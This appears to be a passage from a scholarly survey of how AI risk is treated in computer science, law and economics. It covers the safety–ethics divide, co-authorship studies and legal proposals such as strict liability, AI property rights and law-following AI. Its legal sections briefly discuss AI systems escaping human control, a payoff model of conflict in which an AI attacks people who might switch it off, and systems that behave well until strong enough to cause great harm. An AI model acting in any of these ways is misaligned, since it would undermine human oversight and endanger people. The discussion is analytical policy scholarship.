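In 2024 AAAI set up a new panel on the future of AI research, led by its president, Francesca Rossi. The panel had 24 members and reported on 17 topics, according to Robohub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) lists among its members Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Oren Etzioni, who had all served on the first panel, and Russell, who had not. In a survey of 475 AAAI members quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce artificial general intelligence, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and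 benefits to pursuing general intelligence directly.

Hiring is harder to measure in computer science than in philosophy. The field appears to have no counterpart to Lassiter's study of job advertisements, and a department can hire someone who works on safety for an ordinary machine learning post. Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt are both professors. Steinhardt helped write *Concrete Problems* as a doctoral student at Stanford and now teaches at Berkeley.

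Companies compete with universities for AI researchers. Nur Ahmed and two colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, asked for a single worry about AI, wrote "Leading edge of research is not in universities". The shift affects safety research in particular, because outsiders often can't inspect or retrain the most capable models.

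*Concrete Problems* had six authors, and their careers went the same way. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah left Google for OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, which Amodei runs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also worked at Anthropic for a time. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, started a non-profit research group and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Of the six, only Steinhardt became a professor.

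## The separation of AI safety from AI ethics

While Amodei and colleagues were turning worries about superintelligence into experiments, other computer scientists were studying harm from programs that courts, employers and the police already used. Some of them organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning alongside the NeurIPS conference in 2014. A full conference, now called FAccT, followed in 2018. That year, AAAI and another computing society, the ACM, also started AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 1,775 papers from the two conferences up to July 2025.

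A dispute about criminal justice shows why the subject suited computer science. In 2016 ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. The program's maker answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group.

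Both could be right. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first and 30 in the second will reoffend. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second as likely to reoffend, and in each group 60% of those flagged do. It therefore wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (40%), but only 12 of the 70 in the second (17%). Researchers soon proved that such conflicts are unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect. Reviewers could check the proof, and the subject was plainly not science fiction.

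At the first FAccT conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial programs for classifying gender in photographs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The Ford and MacArthur foundations became major funders of organisations that studied such harms, while donors associated with effective altruism supported work on AI risk. AI ethics and AI safety therefore had different founders, conferences and funders from the start. In a blog post, the linguist Emily Bender objected to journalists' talk of a "schism" between the two fields, calling it ahistorical because the word implies that they were once one.

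### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation by looking at who co-wrote papers. They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences: four on machine learning or AI in general, five on language processing, and FAccT, AIES and the conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 papers, the keyword search had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they also had a language model read each title and abstract and reject papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

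The study labelled each paper by its keywords. A paper was pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list and pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, which gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. The labels are rough, because "explainability" was on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, so two papers on much the same problem could get different labels. "Safety" was also defined broadly. The model's instructions included a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of a safety paper, so most of the safety papers may not concern risks from advanced AI.

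Roytburg and Miller then built two networks. The first linked people who had written a paper together, and treated them as closer the more papers they shared. It included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, about 22% of the total. The second linked papers that had authors in common.

Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself. It is measured as the share of links that join two members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo work on safety, Dev, Eva and Finn work on ethics, and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. The safety researchers have all written with one another, which makes three links. Dev has written with Eva, and Eva with Finn, which makes two more. The only link between the fields is a paper by Cleo and Dev. Five of the six links are within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or about 83%.

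| Links counted | Invented network | Real author network | Real paper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 5 of 6 within a field (83%) | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| Links with a safety member | 3 of 4 within safety (75%) | 73.5% | 46.5% |
| Links with an ethics member | 2 of 3 within ethics (67%) | 68.2% | 61.6% |

The overall figure is higher than either field's own figure because the link between Cleo and Dev counts only once in the overall total but counts in both fields' totals. In the real author network, 83.1% of links join people from the same field, well above the roughly half expected if authors chose partners without regard to field.

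Part of that excess comes from the method, which labels authors by their papers. Every joint paper therefore pulls its co-authors towards the same label. Someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have co-written any of them with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, so strict labels would leave no links between the fields. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to one field or the other, but they do not explain how. Mixed authors made up 51% of the network. The keywords are noisy, but that is still a surprising number of people working in both fields if the two are as isolated as the 83.1% figure suggests.

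To find the people who connect the fields, Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of these chains. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people, and this one would even if the labels meant nothing.

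Their evidence on distance is a little stronger. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, so some of the distance between the fields reflects how scattered AI ethics is.

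Co-authorship also misses most of the ways scholars influence one another. A safety researcher may read FAccT papers, cite them and change a research plan because of them without writing with the people who wrote them. The sample leaves out journals and preprints, and therefore most of the philosophers and lawyers who write about AI. Specialists usually write with others in their own field, so showing that the gap is unusual would require comparing it with the gap between, say, computer vision and robotics.

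### Silence and criticism

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how researchers in AI safety and AI ethics wrote about each other's field. They compared the 1,775 FAccT and AIES papers with 1,780 safety papers, a set that expanded the collection from their review *AI Safety for Everyone*. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined ideas from both. Of all the papers, 95.4% scored low on both scales, which they call disengagement.

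Disengagement, defined as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, is a harsh description of most of these papers. A researcher who writes about how a robot can explore safely has no obvious reason to bring up discrimination in hiring, so the 95.4% figure mostly shows that scientific papers are specialised.

Only 32 of the 3,555 papers were openly hostile to the other field's approach, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely to be hostile as safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%). Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety (40% against 25%), but usually in passing. These counts are approximate because a model scored the papers, and the researchers' own scores matched the model's only moderately at first and better after they had read its reasons.

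Papers that engaged seriously with the other field were often about human values. Safety researchers ask how to make a system learn and follow people's values, and ethics researchers ask whose values those are. None of the papers that engaged seriously with the other field dealt with resistance to adversarial attacks, while about 20% of the others did.

The boundary also depends on what "safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, a study of racial bias in face recognition is AI safety, but they point out that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if such work were outside the field.

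### How people enter each field

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined how people come to think of themselves as AI safety researchers. They presented early work at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and published the study in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They described AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and looked at four things that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

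One account begins with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers online in the evenings. Such a student could become a safety researcher without taking a course from a fairness researcher or attending the FAccT conference. This helps explain why few researchers write papers with people from the other field, since most find co-authors among people they already know.

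Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in the same depth, so their study cannot show which of these habits are unique to AI safety. Fairness researchers also have sympathetic donors and their own meetings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that comparable research on the culture of AI ethics is largely lacking.

The article appeared in a special issue that was openly critical of the AI industry. Tech Policy Press quotes its complaint that mainstream computer science is "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". Krueger, who worked on extinction, remembered computer scientists as dismissive of him. People in both AI safety and AI ethics evidently felt like outsiders in the field.

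Differences between disciplines explain less of the separation than one might expect. In 2021 the journal *AI & Society* published a discourse analysis, a close reading for recurring themes, of 81 books and articles on the ethics of artificial general intelligence. Of these, 38 came from an engineering database, 39 from a philosophy database and 4 from both. The engineering and philosophy texts shared the views that reducing existential risk was the central problem and that people have duties to future generations.

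Technical and philosophical authors differed mainly over who should be in charge. The technical authors wanted more authority for technical experts, while the philosophers favoured democratic control and doubted that anyone was yet an expert on advanced machines. The technical authors also favoured rule-based ethics more and were more inclined to think that an advanced machine could discover moral facts.

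The analysis grouped authors by database rather than training, so it quotes Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, on both sides. Its search terms included "superintelligence" and "AGI", which selected people who already took the subject seriously, so their agreement about existential risk is much less surprising. Even so, the engineers and philosophers in the sample wrote about a common subject that most FAccT authors did not address. The division between safety and ethics existed within both computer science and philosophy, rather than separating the two fields.

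### The charge of distraction

Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, charged that effective altruism was driving AI's research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Some of the movement's donors had put money into OpenAI and Anthropic. Others made related criticisms after the 2023 statement on extinction. An editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that people with bad intentions could use AI to do whatever a rogue machine might do, and much sooner. Richards and colleagues warned in *Noema* that talk of extinction could draw regulators, the public and researchers away from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

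A milder version came from AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in automated decisions. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions on superintelligence undermine effective governance.

One reply to *Nature*, *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That justifies some attention to extinction, but it does not settle how much.

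Other replies deny that the two concerns compete. An essay in TIME argued that independent audits, which had already exposed bias in face recognition, could also catch systems that escape human control. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of present systems can make other existential risks worse. If that is right, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on some present harms. The argument is less useful to someone refused a loan by a biased program, since that injustice would matter even if it had no effect on humanity's survival.

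In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the charge as a causal chain, in which talk of extinction supposedly increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They found most of the links unsupported. They argued that ChatGPT better explains the rise in investment, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they are rich and powerful. In California, the governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

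One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but readers can check the examples themselves. The veto was one political defeat for concern about catastrophe, but it doesn't measure how much of the legislators' time the bill had taken from other AI problems.

### Does one concern crowd out the other?

The best experimental test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants five headlines about AI catastrophe. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

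The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they saw. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop fits the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

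This is good evidence against a simple effect on readers' opinions, at least in the short run. But rating each danger separately doesn't require people to choose between them, as funders and legislators must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, noting that the experiments do not show how funding, expertise and institutional agendas are affected.

The available evidence does not show that AI ethics lost funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. These are only two organisations,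 and interest in all areas of AI had risen since ChatGPT. Their grants might have grown even faster without the discussion of extinction.

AI safety and AI ethics probably compete less for money because they have different donors. If AI safety were not an option, a donor who gives to prevent extinction would be more likely to fund work on pandemics than on biased hiring programs. Competition is harder to avoid when the number of places is fixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. Philosophy departments with a single AI post face a similar choice, and nobody appears to have counted how often they hire a specialist in one field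 over a specialist in the other.

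## Law and AI risk

American law professors wrote about AI long before they wrote about its dangers. In 1992 Lawrence Solum asked in the *North Carolina Law Review* whether an AI could serve as a trustee and manage property for someone else. McGinnis (2010) wrote in *Accelerating AI* that, apart from that article, AI had "not bulked large in legal scholarship". Law is poorly suited to hypothetical dangers such as superintelligent machines, because legal scholars take many of their questions from court cases, and a court usually needs an injured person before it will hear a case.

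### Posner, McGinnis and Calo

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, was well placed to take up AI risk early, but his book *Catastrophe* (2004) gave it little space. The book compared the cost of preventing great disasters with the expected losses from them. In one calculation, Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed that a particle accelerator had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year, which made the expected loss $60 million a year. Parson (2007), reviewing the book in *The Big One*, counted four main risks, which included asteroids and accelerators but not AI. Posner did worry that superintelligent robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us" (quoted in the Mises Institute's *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours*).

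Peter (2005), a blogger who reviewed the book in a post titled *Catastrophe*, was disappointed by this. He guessed that Posner saw AI as an engineering problem that better laws would do little to solve. But deflecting an asteroid is also an engineering problem, and Posner discussed asteroids at length.

In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner complained that law was doing little to control such dangers. *Existential Advocacy* (2024), John Bliss's study of lawyers who work on existential risk, summarises Posner's explanation that lawyers learn to assume whatever favours the client and then persuade others of it, whereas scientists test claims to find out which are true. Posner wanted law schools to recruit more students with scientific training. Bliss also notes that Posner and Cass Sunstein, the two most cited legal scholars in the United States, both wrote books on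 catastrophe without connecting them to the literature on existential risk.

John McGinnis, a professor at Northwestern University, did read that literature. He cited Good's 1965 article and the Singularity Institute, and thought computer hardware would probably match the human brain between 2025 and 2030. He still called the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown, because he thought it depended on machines sharing human malevolence. He argued that a ban on AI would fail because governments wanted AI for their armies and the worst of them would ignore the ban. He recommended that the United States fund research on "friendly AI" instead.

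McGinnis made this argument without discussing Bostrom's paperclip machine, which is dangerous without any malevolence. He came close to the point in a footnote, where he defined friendly AI as AI that avoids harming people "through either malevolence or stupidity". His essay appeared in the *Northwestern University Law Review*'s online companion, which publishes short pieces. He was also teaching a seminar on law and accelerating technology, so at least some law students could study the question in 2010.

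Ryan Calo, of the University of Washington, discussed the danger mainly to explain why he was leaving it out. His 2017 essay in the *UC Davis Law Review*, "Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap", covered topics such as privacy, lost jobs and taxation, and ended with a few pages headed "On the AI Apocalypse". He wrote that a machine deciding to kill everyone was the stuff of science fiction. He also doubted that a machine could destroy humanity by accident while making paperclips, since it would have to be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this combination is possible. Calo found it unlikely but did not explain what would prevent it.

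Calo objected mainly that too much attention to a remote threat would leave less for harms that AI was already causing. Critics made this objection more loudly after 2023. He accepted that even a remote chance of extinction deserved some thought. He based his view of how remote it was on the AI of 2017, when he wrote that nothing in the technical literature pointed towards the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. Within six years a language model had passed the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers.

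### From a student group to an institute

The first organised effort in law came from students. According to the EA Forum's *Legal Priorities Project*, the idea arose around 2018 in an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. In *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, its account of itself, the later organisation LawAI dates the start to 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard and began the work with Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Schuett. In 2020 they set up a non-profit, the Legal Priorities Project.

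The Legal Priorities Project said in its founding statement that it wanted to establish a research field that would first work out which problems legal scholars ought to study and then study them. It hoped to open a centre at a leading British or American law school within two years. Its 2021 research agenda gave AI the same weight as synthetic biology, the design of institutions and research about research, with space governance and animal law as possible additions.

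Bliss found that the group at first put more effort into engineered pandemics than into AI. Its members thought both problems important and neglected, but they could see what a lawyer might do about an unsafe laboratory, such as suing it. Lawyers had no comparable way to work on AI until governments began to consider regulating it.

In its report on 2022, the Legal Priorities Project said that AI would become more central to its work. It had about six full-time staff and spent about $1.1 million that year. It advertised three research posts but filled only one, because most of the well-qualified applicants were new to the subject. It had more success with a competition for papers on how cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophic risks. The competition offered awards of up to $30,000 and drew entries from the established law professors Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, who both won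 second prizes.

The project then dropped its other subjects and became the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* says that its staff grew from 20 to 28 that year and that it spent $5.1 million. The organisation had once struggled to find one experienced researcher, but applications for its research fellowships, which offer training, rose from 638 to 6,089. Some of that increase must reflect the general excitement about AI.

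LawAI also counted more than 30 publications in 2025. These include an article in the *Fordham Law Review* and a book from Oxford University Press, but also policy reports, comments on draft rules and short online pieces, so the total is a poor measure of how much legal scholarship LawAI produced. Much of its work went directly to governments. Winter advised the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose models, and colleagues briefed congressional staff on a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. Donations fund LawAI, which describes itself as an independent think tank. Its founders had hoped for a centre at a leading law school, but LawAI does not mention one in its account of its history.

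### An agenda for law professors

A second group formed among people already teaching in law schools. In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which also funded the philosophy fellowship that year. In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) set out what the participants agreed on, listed questions for others to take up, and announced the Center for Law & AI Risk, where scholars could present drafts to one another. The Center for AI Safety offered legal scholars technical help, including computing power.

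The list has 64 questions, 54 of them sorted into eleven fields of law. They include whether the government takes private property when it shuts down a dangerous model in an emergency, so that the Constitution requires compensation, whether rival companies would break antitrust law by agreeing to pause development, and whether AI companies should pay a tax that slows them to a desirable pace. A constitutional lawyer can answer the shutdown question with ordinary legal materials, without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. *Concrete Problems* had similarly given machine learning researchers problems they could write about using the skills they already had.

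Arbel and colleagues, who credited earlier legal work on the ethics of AI, defined their concern as large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom". That covers bioterrorism, mass surveillance and totalitarianism as well as loss of control. Such a broad definition allows a scholar of police surveillance to take part, which helps a small group grow, but an article answering one of the 64 questions may have little to do with machines that escape human control.

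### Alignment as a principal-agent problem

Arbel and colleagues told their readers that the alignment problem was a version of one they already knew, the principal-agent problem. This arises whenever one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows more about what is going on. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and clients with lawyers.

Law has several ways of dealing with agents who act against the interests of the people they act for. Suppose an estate agent can make $10,000 by steering a client towards a bad deal, and has a 20% chance of being caught. A fine has to exceed $50,000 before cheating loses money on average. Disclosure rules and audits raise the chance of detection, so a smaller fine is enough. Some agents, such as trustees, also owe a duty of loyalty, which applies even in situations that nobody foresaw.

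That last point is close to the problem of the cleaning robot and the vase. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so courts fill the gaps with terms that the parties would obviously have accepted. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the comparison in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", before the San Francisco workshop. A removal worker hired to carry boxes fast knows not to smash a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Custom, law and common sense supply the missing term. A robot trained only to maximise its reward for carrying boxes has no such background.

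The comparison is weaker for enforcement. The $50,000 fine deters the estate agent because the agent has money to lose. An AI system owns nothing, and its makers may not know what it wants. Auditors can usually understand a dishonest manager's accounts, but people may be unable to follow the work of a system much more capable than they are. However, a developer shapes an AI system's goals in training, while an employer has to take workers with the desires they already have. If developers learned to shape those goals reliably, the law would have no conflict of interest to manage.

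Legal scholars have proposed at least three ways to make up for the missing threat of punishment: make the company pay, give the AI system something to lose, or design the system to obey the law.

### Making companies pay

In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Gabriel Weil of Touro University's law school proposed strict liability for AI companies, under which a company pays for the harm its system does however careful it was. Tort law lets people sue for harm that others cause them, but the victim usually has to show that the defendant was careless. That is difficult when nobody knows what adequate care with advanced AI would be. Courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives.

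Strict liability is not enough for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company worth $10 billion releases a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's expected loss is only $1 million, because it can lose at most $10 billion.

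Weil proposes charging the company for the large risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose the same flaw has a 10% chance of first causing a minor accident. If a court would then add about $1 billion in punitive damages, the company's expected cost rises by about $100 million, roughly equal to the expected damage. This gives the company a financial reason to look for the flaw before release. American courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil would allow these awards without either.

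But the court would have to know that the chance was 1 in 10,000. If it is really 1 in 100,000, the right award is a tenth as large, and AI researchers' estimates of such chances vary by far more than a factor of ten. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. A $1 billion award after an accident that did $20 million of damage would be 50 times the ordinary damages. The method also depends on a smaller accident happening first, so it doesn't help with a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to do great harm, which is the case that worried Bostrom most.

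### Giving AI systems something to lose

Peter Salib teaches law at the University of Houston, helps direct the Center for Law & AI Risk and advises the Center for AI Safety. He and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have (Salib 2026). They defended these rights as a way to protect people and left aside whether AI systems deserve them.

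Their argument uses game theory to model people and a powerful AI system that have different goals and can hurt each other. People can attack by switching the system off. The table gives invented payoffs, with the human payoff listed first in each pair.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the AI does, people get more by attacking (5 rather than 3 if the AI is peaceful, 1 rather than 0 if it attacks). The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were peaceful.

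Now suppose lasting peace would let the two sides trade, and trade is worth another 4 to each. Peace then gives each side 7, while attacking a peaceful partner still gives only 5, so neither side gains by breaking the peace. The rights matter because trade requires trust. An AI system has little reason to work for payment if people can legally take the payment back or delete the system once the work is done. A court can also take property away from a system that owns it, which is why Salib and Goldstein consider the rights a foundation for later duties on AI systems.

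Trade does not remove the risk of war. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking still yields 1 and keeping the peace yields 0, so mutual fear can start a conflict that neither wants. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that private rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

More seriously, the payoffs could change as AI improves. If the AI's gain from a successful attack rises from 5 to 8, peace no longer holds. The value of trade could also fall, since a system that can do everything better and more cheaply than people may gain little from trading with them except access to their land and energy. Horses kept their place in the economy for as long as their labour was worth more than their feed. The proposal therefore looks most useful while AI systems are powerful but still need people, though the rights would also help those systems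 accumulate wealth and influence during that time.

### Building in obedience to law

LawAI's main theoretical contribution is "Law-Following AI", a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Winter. It starts from the danger that perfectly loyal AI agents would make it easier to become a dictator. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, some of whom will refuse illegal orders out of conscience or fear of prison. AI agents that did whatever their users wanted would have neither reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen".

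"Law-Following AI" argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when a user requests them, at least where those actions would violate central parts of criminal and constitutional law. It also argues that the law could place duties on AI agents without granting them rights. Christoph Winter, a co-author, made the democratic case for this approach to a committee of the European Parliament in July 2025. He said that laws come from public deliberation, whereas a company decides its values alone, and that agents that follow the law will change their behaviour when a parliament changes it.

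One objection to requiring AI systems to follow the law is that doing so takes judgement. Many crimes depend on what a person intended, and legal scholars disagree about whether a machine can intend anything. Limiting the duty to basic laws reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Another objection is that a dictator who already controls the legislature can make the orders legal. The proposal also does little about loss of control, because a developer who cannot make a system reliably follow instructions cannot make it reliably follow the law either. It helps most against misuse, where the system works as designed but someone gives it harmful orders.

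"Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI" (2026), by a large group that includes O'Keefe and Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University, extends the idea into a programme for joint research with computer scientists. It proposes having AI systems obey legal rules and adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide their reasoning. Developers often give models broad written principles, and judges have long experience applying such language to cases its drafters never imagined. The paper also suggests using legal concepts to design trustworthy systems, much as Arbel and colleagues had looked to the law of principals and agents.

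### A study of the lawyers

Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, wrote the first empirical study of the lawyers in this movement. Over five months in 2021 and 2022, he observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project. Over three years, he also interviewed 53 people with full-time jobs at 18 organisations and attended more than twenty conferences and workshops.

The lawyers Bliss met chose a cause by comparing problems by how many people each affected, how neglected it was, and how much anyone could do about it, and they were prepared to change their minds. Lawyers who work for social change usually begin with a cause or with a community that asks for help. Before acting, the lawyers Bliss met asked what would happen if they did nothing, and they debated at length whether commenting on a United Nations declaration on future generations was worth the time. None of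 them thought the world was very likely to end soon, but they thought the chance was large enough to justify the work.

His interviews also suggest that law was slow to take up AI risk partly because people already worried about it did not think lawyers could help. One participant described a belief within effective altruism that "litigation is useless, law is useless". The movement had advised law students to take highly paid jobs and give money away, so the students most likely to become scholars of AI risk were being encouraged to do something else.

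Bliss acknowledges that he was close to the people he studied. He moved from observing the project to joining its strategic discussions, and he invited participants to comment on a draft. The project's report for 2022 shows a closer tie, listing him as a senior research fellow on a one-year residency and *Existential Advocacy* among its research papers. He did criticize the group on some points, noting that it was disproportionately white, male and educated at elite universities. The study is good evidence of how these lawyers made decisions, but it cannot show why most law professors ignored the subject, because Bliss did not interview them.

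### What student editors can and cannot check

An author who can submit to many law reviews at once needs only one acceptance. If each of 50 reviews has an independent 5% chance of accepting an article, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the author may know within a few months. A philosopher with the same 5% chance at each journal, who has to submit to one at a time and wait six months for each decision, would need ten years on average to get an article accepted.

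In practice, the chances of acceptance at different reviews are not independent, since student editors read the same news and may share tastes. But the calculation shows why an unfamiliar topic can get started more easily in law. Martínez and Winter sent "Protecting Future Generations: A Global Survey of Legal Academics" to a number of general law reviews. By the end of 2022, several had accepted it and others were still considering it, so Martínez and Winter could wait for a better offer. Student editors may also be more open to a question like AI risk than professors who settled on their research interests decades ago.

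Student editors have trouble judging whether an article on a technical subject is right, so they look for other signs of quality. Leah Christensen and Julie Oseid surveyed law review editors for a 2007 article and found that those at highly ranked schools gave weight to the author's credentials. A new topic can therefore get into print quickly but have trouble reaching the most prestigious reviews unless a well-known professor writes about it.

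The system also lets through mistakes that a specialist would probably catch. *Existential Advocacy*, which appeared in the student-edited *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, says that the European Union's AI Act bans high-risk AI systems and limits training runs above 10²⁵ operations. The Act allows high-risk systems under conditions, and it places extra duties on models above that threshold but does not limit training. Calo's essay misstates Bostrom's simulation argument. He joked that Bostrom must be wrong about something, because if AI kills everyone, our descendants cannot be running the computer simulation in which Bostrom thinks we live. But Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true, and one of them is that humanity will probably die out before it can run such simulations.

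Neither mistake affects its article's main argument, and expert reviewers miss errors too. Law reviews are unusually thorough about footnotes, which students check, often one by one. Legal scholars also collect criticism before they submit, and Bliss had presented his work at six universities and conferences. That works well when someone in the audience knows the technical subject. In a new field often no one does, which is a practical reason for workshops that mix lawyers with computer scientists.

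### Hiring and opinion in law schools

Lassiter's study of philosophy job advertisements appears to have no counterpart for law schools. Law schools often hire people to teach standard courses such as contracts or constitutional law and leave them free to choose their research. Seven of the eight scholars who signed the 2024 agenda were professors of some rank, at universities including Alabama, Minnesota, Fordham and Utah. Their biographies list fields such as civil procedure, cybersecurity and the law of searches. These examples show that a law professor can work on AI risk, but not that any school sought to hire someone who did.

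A few appointments come closer. Winter is now assistant professor of law and AI at Cambridge. Martínez is a fellow and instructor at the University of Chicago Law School. Kolt, whom the Legal Priorities Project listed as a research affiliate in 2022, leads an AI governance laboratory in Jerusalem. Their early connection with the project evidently did not prevent them from getting university posts.

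Evidence about what legal academics think is just as thin. Martínez and Winter surveyed about 500 of them in several countries. According to Bliss, the survey showed that they generally believe legal action today can affect existential risk and the long-term future. But the survey was run by two founders of the Legal Priorities Project, and scholars who cared about future generations may have been more likely to respond. Its questions were also mainly about protecting future people, which most lawyers probably associate with climate change. A professor could strongly agree that the law should do more for future generations without taking seriously the risk of a machine escaping human control.

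## Economics and AI risk

Economists often weigh a small chance of a very large loss. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the worst cases can dominate such a calculation even when they are very unlikely. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 2 chance of costing $1 billion, a 1 in 4 chance of costing $2 billion, a 1 in 8 chance of costing $4 billion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $500 million to the expected loss, so the total has no limit.

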